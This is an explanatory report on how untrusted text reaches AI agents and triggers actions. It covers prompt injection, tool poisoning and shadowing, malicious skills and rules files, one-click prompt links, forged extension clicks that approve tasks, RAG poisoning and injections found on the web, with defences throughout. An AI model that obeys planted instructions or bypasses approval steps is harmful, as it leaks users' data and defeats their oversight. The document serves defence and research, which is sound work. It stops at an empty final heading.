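# The attack surface of AI agents: where untrusted text gets in and what it can set off

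## How an agent turns text into action

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it read data, call tools and act over several steps. Examples include coding assistants that edit and run software, office assistants that sort mail, and browsers that fill in forms. The model only produces text. The surrounding program acts on that text by sending an email, saving a file or running a command. Anyone who can get text into the model's input therefore has some chance of influencing what the program does next. An agent's attack surface consists of all the places where such text can get in and all the channels through which it can cause harm.

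### The agent loop

OpenAI has described the cycle in detail for Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out these steps:

1. The program assembles a prompt. In Codex this holds definitions of the available tools, standing instructions for the model, a note on which folders and network connections the agent may use, further instructions gathered from several places on the user's side, and the name of the working directory. The user's actual request comes last.
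2. The system turns the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the model computes new tokens from them.
3. The system turns the new tokens back into text, and the program parses it. The text is either a message for the user or a tool call: structured output, naming a tool and its arguments, which the surrounding program carries out.
4. After a tool call, the program appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again.

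The loop runs until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and a single request can take hundreds of calls. Each new prompt normally begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged. Codex's developers want this because it lets the server reuse earlier computation. As a result, the model still reads a web page from the agent's third step at the thirtieth, along with its own earlier output. The context window, the single sequence of text (and images) that the model reads before producing its next output, has a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

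Some of the tool definitions in step 1 come from outside suppliers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a command can access. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

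### One sequence of tokens

Programs do label the parts of a prompt. OpenAI (2025) documents the labels for its gpt-oss models in a guide to the harmony format. Every message has one of five roles, ranked from highest to lowest priority in case of conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs the name of a weather function with the city as its argument, followed by a special token that signals the program to stop the model and run the function. The program writes the result, 20 degrees and sunny, into a new message under the function's name, adds it to the end of the string and starts the model again. The model then receives the instructions, the forecast and the labels as one row of numbers.

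Training teaches the model to give tool messages little authority, but nothing in the computation enforces this. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can permanently prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no separate input for values; inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to prioritise instructions, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between the two.

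*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how much role tags count inside a model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to detect which role tag surrounds a passage. They put identical web text inside every tag so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. When they ran the probes on a gardening conversation in gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% on average as reasoning. The score was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags, so writing that sounded like reasoning registered as reasoning whatever its label. Attacks also succeeded more often where the probes found more confusion about roles. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where they found the least confusion to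 70% where they found the most. A program that stops outsiders from forging the real tags therefore blocks only the crudest kind of impersonation.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. They consider models that map trusted and untrusted text to vectors with one and the same function and then process both in the same layers. Take one such vector, and suppose that it is equally likely to come from either kind of text. The best possible guess about its origin is wrong with probability

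P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.98 the best guess is still wrong once in a hundred. For single words the overlap is plain, since "write" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email. Deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects the words around it, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as authorising a tool call depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how somebody encoded it.

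This rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often a well-trained model fails. The condition is quite weak in one respect, because a model that obeyed every injected instruction in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it. The theorem also does not cover systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool call may go ahead, or models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text. *ASIDE* (2025) goes partway toward separate encoders by rotating the vectors of data tokens, so that a word has one vector as an instruction and another as data. According to the paper, simply fine-tuning a standard model enforces no separation. The rotation removes the overlap between instructions and data at the input, but the program still has to know which text to rotate, and the later layers still mix instructions with data.

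### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its user or operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the user's message, usually to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in data the agent reads, such as a web page. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate does not need access to the recruiter's system.

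Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They pointed out that once an application fetches text on its own, an attacker can reach other people's systems remotely by leaving instructions on a page that a search will find, sending them in an email, or hiding them in an image. They tested this on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser. In one test, the planted text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name but didn't specify how. Bing Chat made small talk about the user's job, asked whether the user wrote under a real name, and later offered a link with the name encoded in it. Bing Chat also blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they came from a page.

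Their other main target was a mock assistant with search, email, an address book and a memory. The injected text spread by email to the user's contacts, and after a reset it compromised the assistant again when the assistant read its old notes. These demonstrations show only that such attacks are possible. Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, the mock assistant's tools returned only prepared content, and the effect on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was considerably weaker inside larger programs.

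Models have since become harder to fool with bare commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025 that looked like an ordinary follow-up email about a company restructuring.

### Who the attacker is

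Most work on agents assumes that the attacker can write a web page, an email, a support ticket or a product description, but cannot alter the agent's program, tools or rules. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes this threat model as "The adversary controls content, not code." *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) likewise gives the attacker no access to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the model's weights or the machine it runs on.

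The trust boundary is the line between what the system's owner controls and what outsiders can influence. A stranger's email is outside the boundary, and the company's payment key is inside it. The model is harder to place. Mellafe Zuvic puts it outside, although the owner chose it and may host it. *SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists the model's weights among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system, yet treats the model's output as untrusted code. The two positions are compatible because an attacker can steer a model without tampering with it. In security engineering, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority, and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

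Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list insiders, compromised services and attackers who poison a model or a software package before anyone installs it. The content-only threat model mostly excludes these. The supplier of an outside tool is a borderline case, because the supplier writes the tool description that the model reads, even without access to the agent's code.

### Sources, sinks and the paths between them

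A designer has to work out which text can lead to which action. A source is a point where text an attacker can influence enters the agent's context. A sink is an output path that can cause harm when an attacker influences what the agent sends through it. OpenAI uses this source-sink analysis for ChatGPT and says an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Reading a hostile web page does little harm if the agent can't act afterwards, and the ability to send email is safe enough while only trusted people can influence the messages.

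*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces this vocabulary to the information-flow control of the 1970s, in which rules govern how data may move between security classes. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to agent code. It lists several possible sources of untrusted text, including user instructions, retrieved documents, web content, memory, model outputs and external tools.

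OpenAI sees a practical advantage in limiting the sink, meaning the action that untrusted text could trigger, because the limit holds even when manipulation succeeds. A filter on incoming text has to recognise the manipulation, which OpenAI's engineers compare to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Companies limit human staff in the same way. A support clerk will sometimes believe a false story, so the refund system caps what the clerk can pay out.

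A path is a route by which text from a given source can affect a given sink. In ordinary software an analyst can trace a path by following a value from one variable to the next, but in an agent the path runs through a model that rewords and summarises text. Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path. The text, or a paraphrase of it, may appear in the arguments of a tool call. It may change which tool the model calls without any of its words appearing in the call. Or it may be stored in memory and affect a later session. To detect an influence on the choice of tool, their auditing program replaces the suspect text with something neutral and checks whether the model still makes the call. On 400 test scenarios the program scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed paths and false alarms, against 0.52 for an earlier method that looks mainly at which tools ran in which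 order. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the same three kinds of path, which probably raised their program's score.

The best-known special case is the "lethal trifecta", described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Willison, the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to fetch the data and send it out. The untrusted content is a source, external communication is a sink, and the private data gives the attacker a reason to use the path between them. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. The rule is easy to remember and covers exfiltration, the moving of private data to someone who should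 not have it. It does not cover attacks that make an agent delete files or open a door, which don't require private data.

### An office assistant with 20 pairs

A fictional office assistant, used here as an example, has four sources and five sinks, which make 20 source-sink pairs. Its sources are its configuration files and tool descriptions, the mail and web pages it reads, the results its tools return, and its memory of earlier sessions. Its sinks are sending email and network requests, showing formatted answers with links and images, running code, writing logs, and unlocking the office door for visitors.

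| Source | Network and email | Formatted display | Code runner | Logs | Door lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and tool descriptions | Setup → email | Setup → display | Setup → code | Setup → logs | Setup → door |
| Mail and web pages | Mail → email | Mail → display | Mail → code | Mail → logs | Mail → door |
| Tool results | Results → email | Results → display | Results → code | Results → logs | Results → door |
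| Memory | Memory → email | Memory → display | Memory → code | Memory → logs | Memory → door |

A pair in the table matters only if a path connects its two ends. Suppose the program never offers the door tool in a session that has read outside mail. Then a stranger's email cannot trigger the tool in that session, and the direct path from mail to door is blocked. An indirect path may remain if the assistant saves a note about the email and a later session that has the door tool reads the note. Requiring a receptionist to confirm at the lock itself would block both paths, provided that the model cannot supply the confirmation and the receptionist actually checks who is outside. The path from mail to logs may not depend on any decision by the model. If the program records every step, the stranger's text enters the log as soon as the assistant opens the email.

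## Instructions loaded before the task: configuration files, tool descriptions and links

When the fictional office assistant opens its first email, its context already holds a good deal of text, and its owner wrote only part of it. The table shows who else can add text at this stage.

| Text | Usual writer | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's operator | Supply a value that the operator's program pastes into the prompt |
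| Repository instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | The project's developers | Publish a repository that others copy, or get a change accepted |
| Skill files | A colleague or an unknown publisher | Upload a skill to a public registry |
| Tool names and descriptions | The supplier of an MCP server | Run the server, or take it over |
| First user message | The user | Send a link that contains a prompt, or run code on the page where the user types |

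A skill file is a document of reusable instructions for one kind of task. According to *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), it usually has a header specifying when to load the skill and a body of instructions, and often includes scripts for the agent to run before it starts the task.

### Why early text carries more weight

Models learn to give some instructions priority over others, and text that loads early tends to rank near the top. In OpenAI's harmony format, for example, the definitions of outside tools go into the developer message, which outranks the user's message. A tool's supplier can therefore end up with more authority over the model than the user whose files are at risk.

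Text loaded before the task is also supposed to contain instructions. Instructions to an AI look suspicious on a web page, but they are the purpose of a skill file, and Yang and colleagues note that agents treat the file's contents as authoritative guidance.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how the system prompt affects whether models follow links in emails. It tested eleven models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts. GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the system prompt put security first and 97% when it stressed efficiency. In a smaller experiment with two Gemini models, rewording the system prompt changed the results far more than rewording the user prompt. The system prompt both comes first and carries the system label, so these results don't separate the effects of position and label.

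An attacker can exploit a system prompt that they did not write and cannot edit. Litvak's best prompts had the model compare the sender's domain with the link's domain. They caught up to 93.7% of the phishing while blocking 3.8% of the legitimate mail. When attackers registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the link, the detection rate of such prompts fell by up to half.

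### Repository rules and skills

Coding agents look for instruction files in whatever repository they open. An attacker can publish a repository with a hostile rules file and wait for a developer to copy it. The developer's agent then treats the file as the project's own configuration and may run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) summarises AIShellJack, which tested 314 attack texts of this kind on AI code editors. Success rates ranged from 41% for attempts to gain lasting access to 84% for data theft. These figures are second-hand, and the survey's own numbers are not always consistent (the abstract gives 42 attack techniques, the introduction 31).

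Editors load rules files by design, so there is no single bug to patch. But in August 2025, Microsoft fixed a related flaw that let GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval step by editing a settings file.

Attackers can also distribute malicious skills through public marketplaces. Yang and colleagues cite reports from February 2026 of 1,184 malicious packages in the ClawHub registry, about a fifth of the skills there. Some posed as productivity aids and installed software that steals passwords. Ordinary security scanners look for dangerous source code, so they miss dangerous instructions written in prose. Maloyan and Namiot compared four coding platforms. They list a marketplace review for GitHub Copilot extensions but none for Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI Codex.

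### Tool descriptions

An agent has to read a tool's description to know when to call the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for hiding instructions in that description. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, connected the coding agent Cursor to a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and a file that typically holds credentials for other tools. The agent then sent both to the tool's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog left out part of the call's contents, including the keys.

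A second experiment used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered addition. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool, which made the agent address every message to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The attack worked without the malicious tool being called, because all the descriptions sit in one context and text in one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

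A supplier can also replace a tool's harmless description with a harmful one after the user has approved the tool, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The user's earlier approval then covers the new description.

Invariant Labs demonstrated these attacks on one client and did not measure success rates. It announced no vendor patch in its notice, because the weakness was that MCP generally treats descriptions as trustworthy. Ten days later, Invariant Labs launched a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Maloyan and Namiot also describe a variant that works through logging tools.

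### Role markers in prompt templates

Operators usually have a program build prompts by inserting variable text, such as a support ticket, into a template of fixed instructions. If the program combines everything into a single string, a customer can type role markers into the ticket, and whatever follows them looks like a new system message.

*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tests whether escaping, a common practice in web programming, prevents this. Handlebars, a widely used templating engine, can insert text raw or escape it first. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with harmless codes, so that a browser displays them instead of interpreting them. Handlebars doesn't escape square brackets, colons or hash signs because they have no special meaning in HTML. Escaping therefore breaks role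 markers in chat formats that build them from angle brackets, but leaves the markers in other formats intact.

The table gives Rashidi's results for GPT-4o mini. The last two columns show how often the model dropped its real task and followed the injected instruction.

| Marker format | Characters | Markers that survive escaping | Raw | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML tags | Angle brackets | None | 94% | 75% |
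| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | None | 56% | 12% |
| ChatML | Angle brackets | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | Angle and square brackets | A third | 33% | 0% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" labels | Colons | All | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | All | 88% | 88% |
| No markers | None | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |

Removing markers is unlikely to solve the problem. In the bottom row, a bare instruction worked 88% of the time, more often than one with forged Llama 3 or ChatML markers. One possible reason is that each format also wrapped the operator's genuine instructions in its own markers, which may have helped the model recognise them.

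Across all formats, escaping reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4.1 mini, the drop from 96% to 94% could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt with or without escaping, so the choice of model mattered far more than the slot. All four are small or old models by late 2026. The 5,760 trials also reused only 16 scenarios, and the forged markers reached the models as ordinary text. Software that runs a model locally may convert a marker left intact into a real control token, and Rashidi expects escaping to help more there.

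Handlebars doesn't need a patch, because its escaping works as intended for web pages. Rashidi recommends leaving the escaping on, neutralising the markers of the chat format in use, and keeping instructions and data in separate channels where possible.

### Links that fill in the user's message

Some assistants accept a prompt in a web address. Clicking the link opens the assistant, enters the prompt and, in some products, runs it immediately. If an attacker wrote the link, the model receives the attacker's words as the user's own message, with the user's authority.

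*Reprompt* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack of this kind on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site. One click ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session, and Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server. The researchers could obtain the user's name, location and a summary of the last conversation. Copilot's safeguard against leaking such data covered only the first web request. The theft continued after the victim closed the chat. Because later instructions came from the server, nobody could tell from the link what the attacker was after.

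Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026. Varonis does not cite an entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. CVE-2026-24307, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from the same month but covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, a business product that Varonis says Reprompt did not affect.

The business product had a similar weakness. In SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, a link to Copilot's enterprise search could extract emails, security codes and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. The January patch for Reprompt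 had evidently left open another way for a link to supply a prompt. Such a prompt could also include an instruction to remember something, and the effect would then outlast the session.

### Forged clicks and forged prompts

Browser extensions can forge a user's message to the agent without using a link. The attacker needs more access than the sender of a hostile email, because the attacker's code must already be running in the victim's browser. That code may come from a malicious extension or from a compromised update to a legitimate one. An extension can normally only change web pages, so forging the message gives the attacker the agent's wider access.

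The Claude for Chrome extension lets Anthropic's Claude read and operate web pages for the user. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX found that the extension carried out instructions from any script on the claude.ai site, including scripts that other extensions had put there. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

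Another company, Manifold Security, then found that Claude for Chrome never checked whether a person had made the click that starts a task, so a different extension could forge it. This flaw is narrower than the one from April because the attacker can't choose the wording of the task. In the default mode, the user also has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold rated the severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently, and Manifold rated the severity 9.6.

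Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying issue. The Hacker News unpacked the extension's current version in July and confirmed that it still had the flaw, with no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

Other products had the same weakness as Anthropic's. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security demonstrated it on five browser products. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and the researchers' extension inserted its own code into that page. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in Edge in July.

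In November, Forever Security showed that the approval step can fail too. Claude Dispatch passes tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes how an extension on claude.ai sent prompts as the user and asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated but agreed after a follow-up message in the user's name. The approval requests appeared on the page the extension controlled, so the extension clicked "Allow" itself. The test package only opened the Calculator app, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

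Anthropic told the researchers in October that it would retire Dispatch. In early November, existing users could still use it, according to Anthropic's help page. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman warns that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the computer, but he has not yet published a test of those features.

### Checks before the text gets in

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tool descriptions to defend against rug pulls. The client stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each approved description and refuses the tool if the text changes and no longer matches the hash. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, so someone has to read the full text that the model will receive, including anything the interface normally hides, both initially and after every legitimate update.

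Maloyan and Namiot describe a proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which suppliers cryptographically sign their tool definitions and cannot alter a version after release. Registries could apply the same rules to skills. A signature proves who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but a thief can also sign a fake productivity skill. Signing therefore helps mainly when the user has some reason to trust the signer, or when a registry removes everything from a publisher caught distributing malicious skills.

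Screening can catch some of the rest. Yang and colleagues built a gateway that searches each skill for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model for a verdict. On 1,650 skill files, about 150 of them malicious, it caught 77% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 17 harmless ones, compared with 756 for an older scanner, ClawVet. The test covered only attackers who didn't know about the gateway. Files that match no pattern skip the language model by default, so an attacker who had studied the patterns would probably do better. For repository rules files, a sensible equivalent is to have the agent ask before loading any from a newly copied project, and to review changes to them as carefully as changes to code.

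The simplest control for links that carry a prompt is to put the prompt in the input box and wait for the user to send it. Varonis advises users to read such prompts first, and vendors to treat them as untrusted through every later step. Waiting would have stopped Reprompt from running on a single click, although some people will send a long prompt unread. The confirmation also has to come from a person. Manifold proposed a one-line fix for Claude for Chrome that rejects clicks the browser marks as made by a script. For Dispatch, the approval dialog could have appeared in the desktop application, where a browser extension cannot normally press the button.

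## Retrieved data: web pages, email, documents and images

After the office assistant has loaded its instructions and received a request, it fetches what it needs, such as today's mail, an expenses policy or a supplier's website. Strangers wrote much of this text. They have less influence over the assistant than the supplier of a tool description does, because models learn to give retrieved text little authority and the assistant may never open what they wrote. But they need no access to the victim's setup, and they can leave text in a thousand places at almost no cost.

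### How a passage reaches the model

A company's documents rarely fit into a context window, so an assistant usually searches them and reads only what the search returns. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical system works like this:

1. A program splits every document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.
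3. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector too.
4. The program ranks the passages by the similarity of their vectors to the question's vector.
5. The program pastes the top k passages into the context, next to the question.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

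Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about travel expenses has the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. The finance department's policy is at (4, 3) and scores 24/25, or 0.96. The canteen menu is at (5, 0) and scores 15/25, or 0.60. Somebody then adds a passage at (5, 12), which has length 13 and scores 63/65, or 0.97. If the assistant retrieves the two highest-scoring passages (k = 2), it now reads the new passage first and the policy second. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

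### Two conditions for an attack

The attacker needs the search to return the passage and the model to follow it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed given retrieved)

A low success rate per question can still make an attack likely to succeed over many questions. Suppose the search returns a planted passage for 40% of employees' questions, and the model follows it in 5% of those cases. The attack succeeds on 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of questions. Over 100 questions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes independent attempts, and it overstates the risk if a model that resists a passage once tends to resist it again.

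Zou, Geng and colleagues designed *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the best-known attack on such systems, to meet these two conditions. Their planted passages were meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, not to make an agent act. With five passages per target question in a collection of millions of texts, the attack worked about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the planted passages only had to outrank the genuine ones on the same question. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance, which is generous to the attacker.

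On the open web, attackers have to guess what users or their agents will search for, and they rely on search engine optimisation (SEO) instead of vector similarity to get their pages retrieved. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two fraudulent sites that used this method. One was full of phrases that a developer, or a developer's agent, would search for when a software package fails to install. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and targeted searches for DeBank's login page.

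Zscaler, a security company, also tested how 26 models judged the fake DeBank site. None accepted the fake when the genuine site was also in the context. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context had other web sources but not the genuine site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the fake was the only source. One error in 26 in each case is a small effect, but it suggests that the two factors in the formula are linked, because an attacker who fills all k places also removes the passages that would have exposed the fraud.

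The fixes here concern who can add to the collection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, notes that most researchers treat retrieved collections as trusted, but calls them "partially trusted". That fits a company wiki, where outsiders can't write but employees can upload a customer's file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends lists of permitted sources, labels that record each passage's origin, and filtering at the time of retrieval. It also points out that even without an attacker, a search can return documents the user has no right to see. The search program should therefore check the user's permissions before it ranks any documents.

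### Who can write to each channel

Search ranking matters less in some channels than in others. An assistant that summarises the inbox reads every new message, however irrelevant.

| Channel | Who can put text there | Chance that the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone with a website, and anyone who can post a comment, review or job advertisement on someone else's | Depends on search ranking and links |
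| Email | Anyone who knows the address | High if the assistant sorts or summarises the inbox |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation, if the calendar shows it before the user accepts | High when the user asks about that day |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, and the outside author of any file a colleague uploads | Depends on the search |
| Submissions, such as CVs and court filings | The applicant or litigant | Nearly certain, because reading them is the task |

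Email gives outsiders the most direct access to an agent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack on an assistant with several data sources may not need direct input from the user. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a zero-click attack that began with an email.

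The title, place and description of a calendar invitation are all free text. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) lists invitations alongside web pages as a channel for attackers, and researchers have used one to operate devices in a home. A sensible setting keeps the assistant from seeing invitations from unknown senders until the user accepts them.

The writer of a submission has an open interest in the result. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in US court filings and, once caught, had hidden more. A year earlier Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned that one side could give the court's summarising tool instructions that the judge never sees and the other side can't answer. Lawyers who tested hidden instructions on several models found that some detected them quickly and others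 didn't.

### An attack that read like office mail

OpenAI has published most of the text of the restructuring email mentioned earlier. The email worked in 50% of tests. In these tests, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to the company's process for new employees.

The attacker's message opened with a pleasantry, mentioned a meeting the week before and listed three tasks. Two of them, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department, were ordinary office work unrelated to the theft. The other told the assistant to collect an employee's name and address from elsewhere in the inbox. The attacker also wrote that the assistant was authorised to do this, and described the destination for the data as a compliance system.

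A filter that looks for orders to disregard earlier instructions won't catch such a message, because it contains none. Recognising the fraud requires knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system, which can't be determined from the email alone. OpenAI reports that products that screen incoming text for injections don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

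The 50% is probably close to the probability that the assistant follows the injected instructions once it has retrieved the email, since the user had asked for all of the day's mail. The request also suited the attacker unusually well because it covered the email's subject and told the assistant to follow up every source. OpenAI doesn't report the number of trials or any results for narrower requests, so the figure can't be applied to everyday use of an inbox assistant.

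### Injections on live websites

Injections are easier to count on the public web than in email, which is private. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searching Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

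In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Under 2% were in comments and other user posts, although a stranger leaving a hostile comment on a respectable site is the most familiar picture of the threat. The next table gives the main purposes of the injections across all three data sources. One injection can count towards several purposes.

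| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce rubbish | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Much of this comes from a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect their text. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the injections, and one of them, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on half of all the hosts. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of the pages from a year earlier in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the pages they found there already had an injection.

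Google also searched Common Crawl and reported similar results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, SEO and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the initial count may have been very small.

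A later survey, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), covered only HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. It examined 217 million responses from September 2026 and found 7,959 sites that sent headers addressed to AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to other resources. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sites sent pranks.

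Andrews also put test headers in front of three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default the models noticed the headers and did not act on them. In separate runs where the user asked them to do whatever the site said, they complied in seven of nine. Users can have good reasons for such prompts, such as wanting an agent to install software from a setup guide. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly leave out tasks in which the agent has to act on text it retrieves. Defences that reject all such text therefore look better in tests than they would in use.

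The surveys probably make attackers look cruder than they are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, and so did Google in its first step. The security company Forcepoint did too, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Such a search would miss an attack like the restructuring email, which contained none of these phrases. Common Crawl also misses most social media, everything behind a login, and any page that a server shows only to AI agents.

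### Criminal use in 2026

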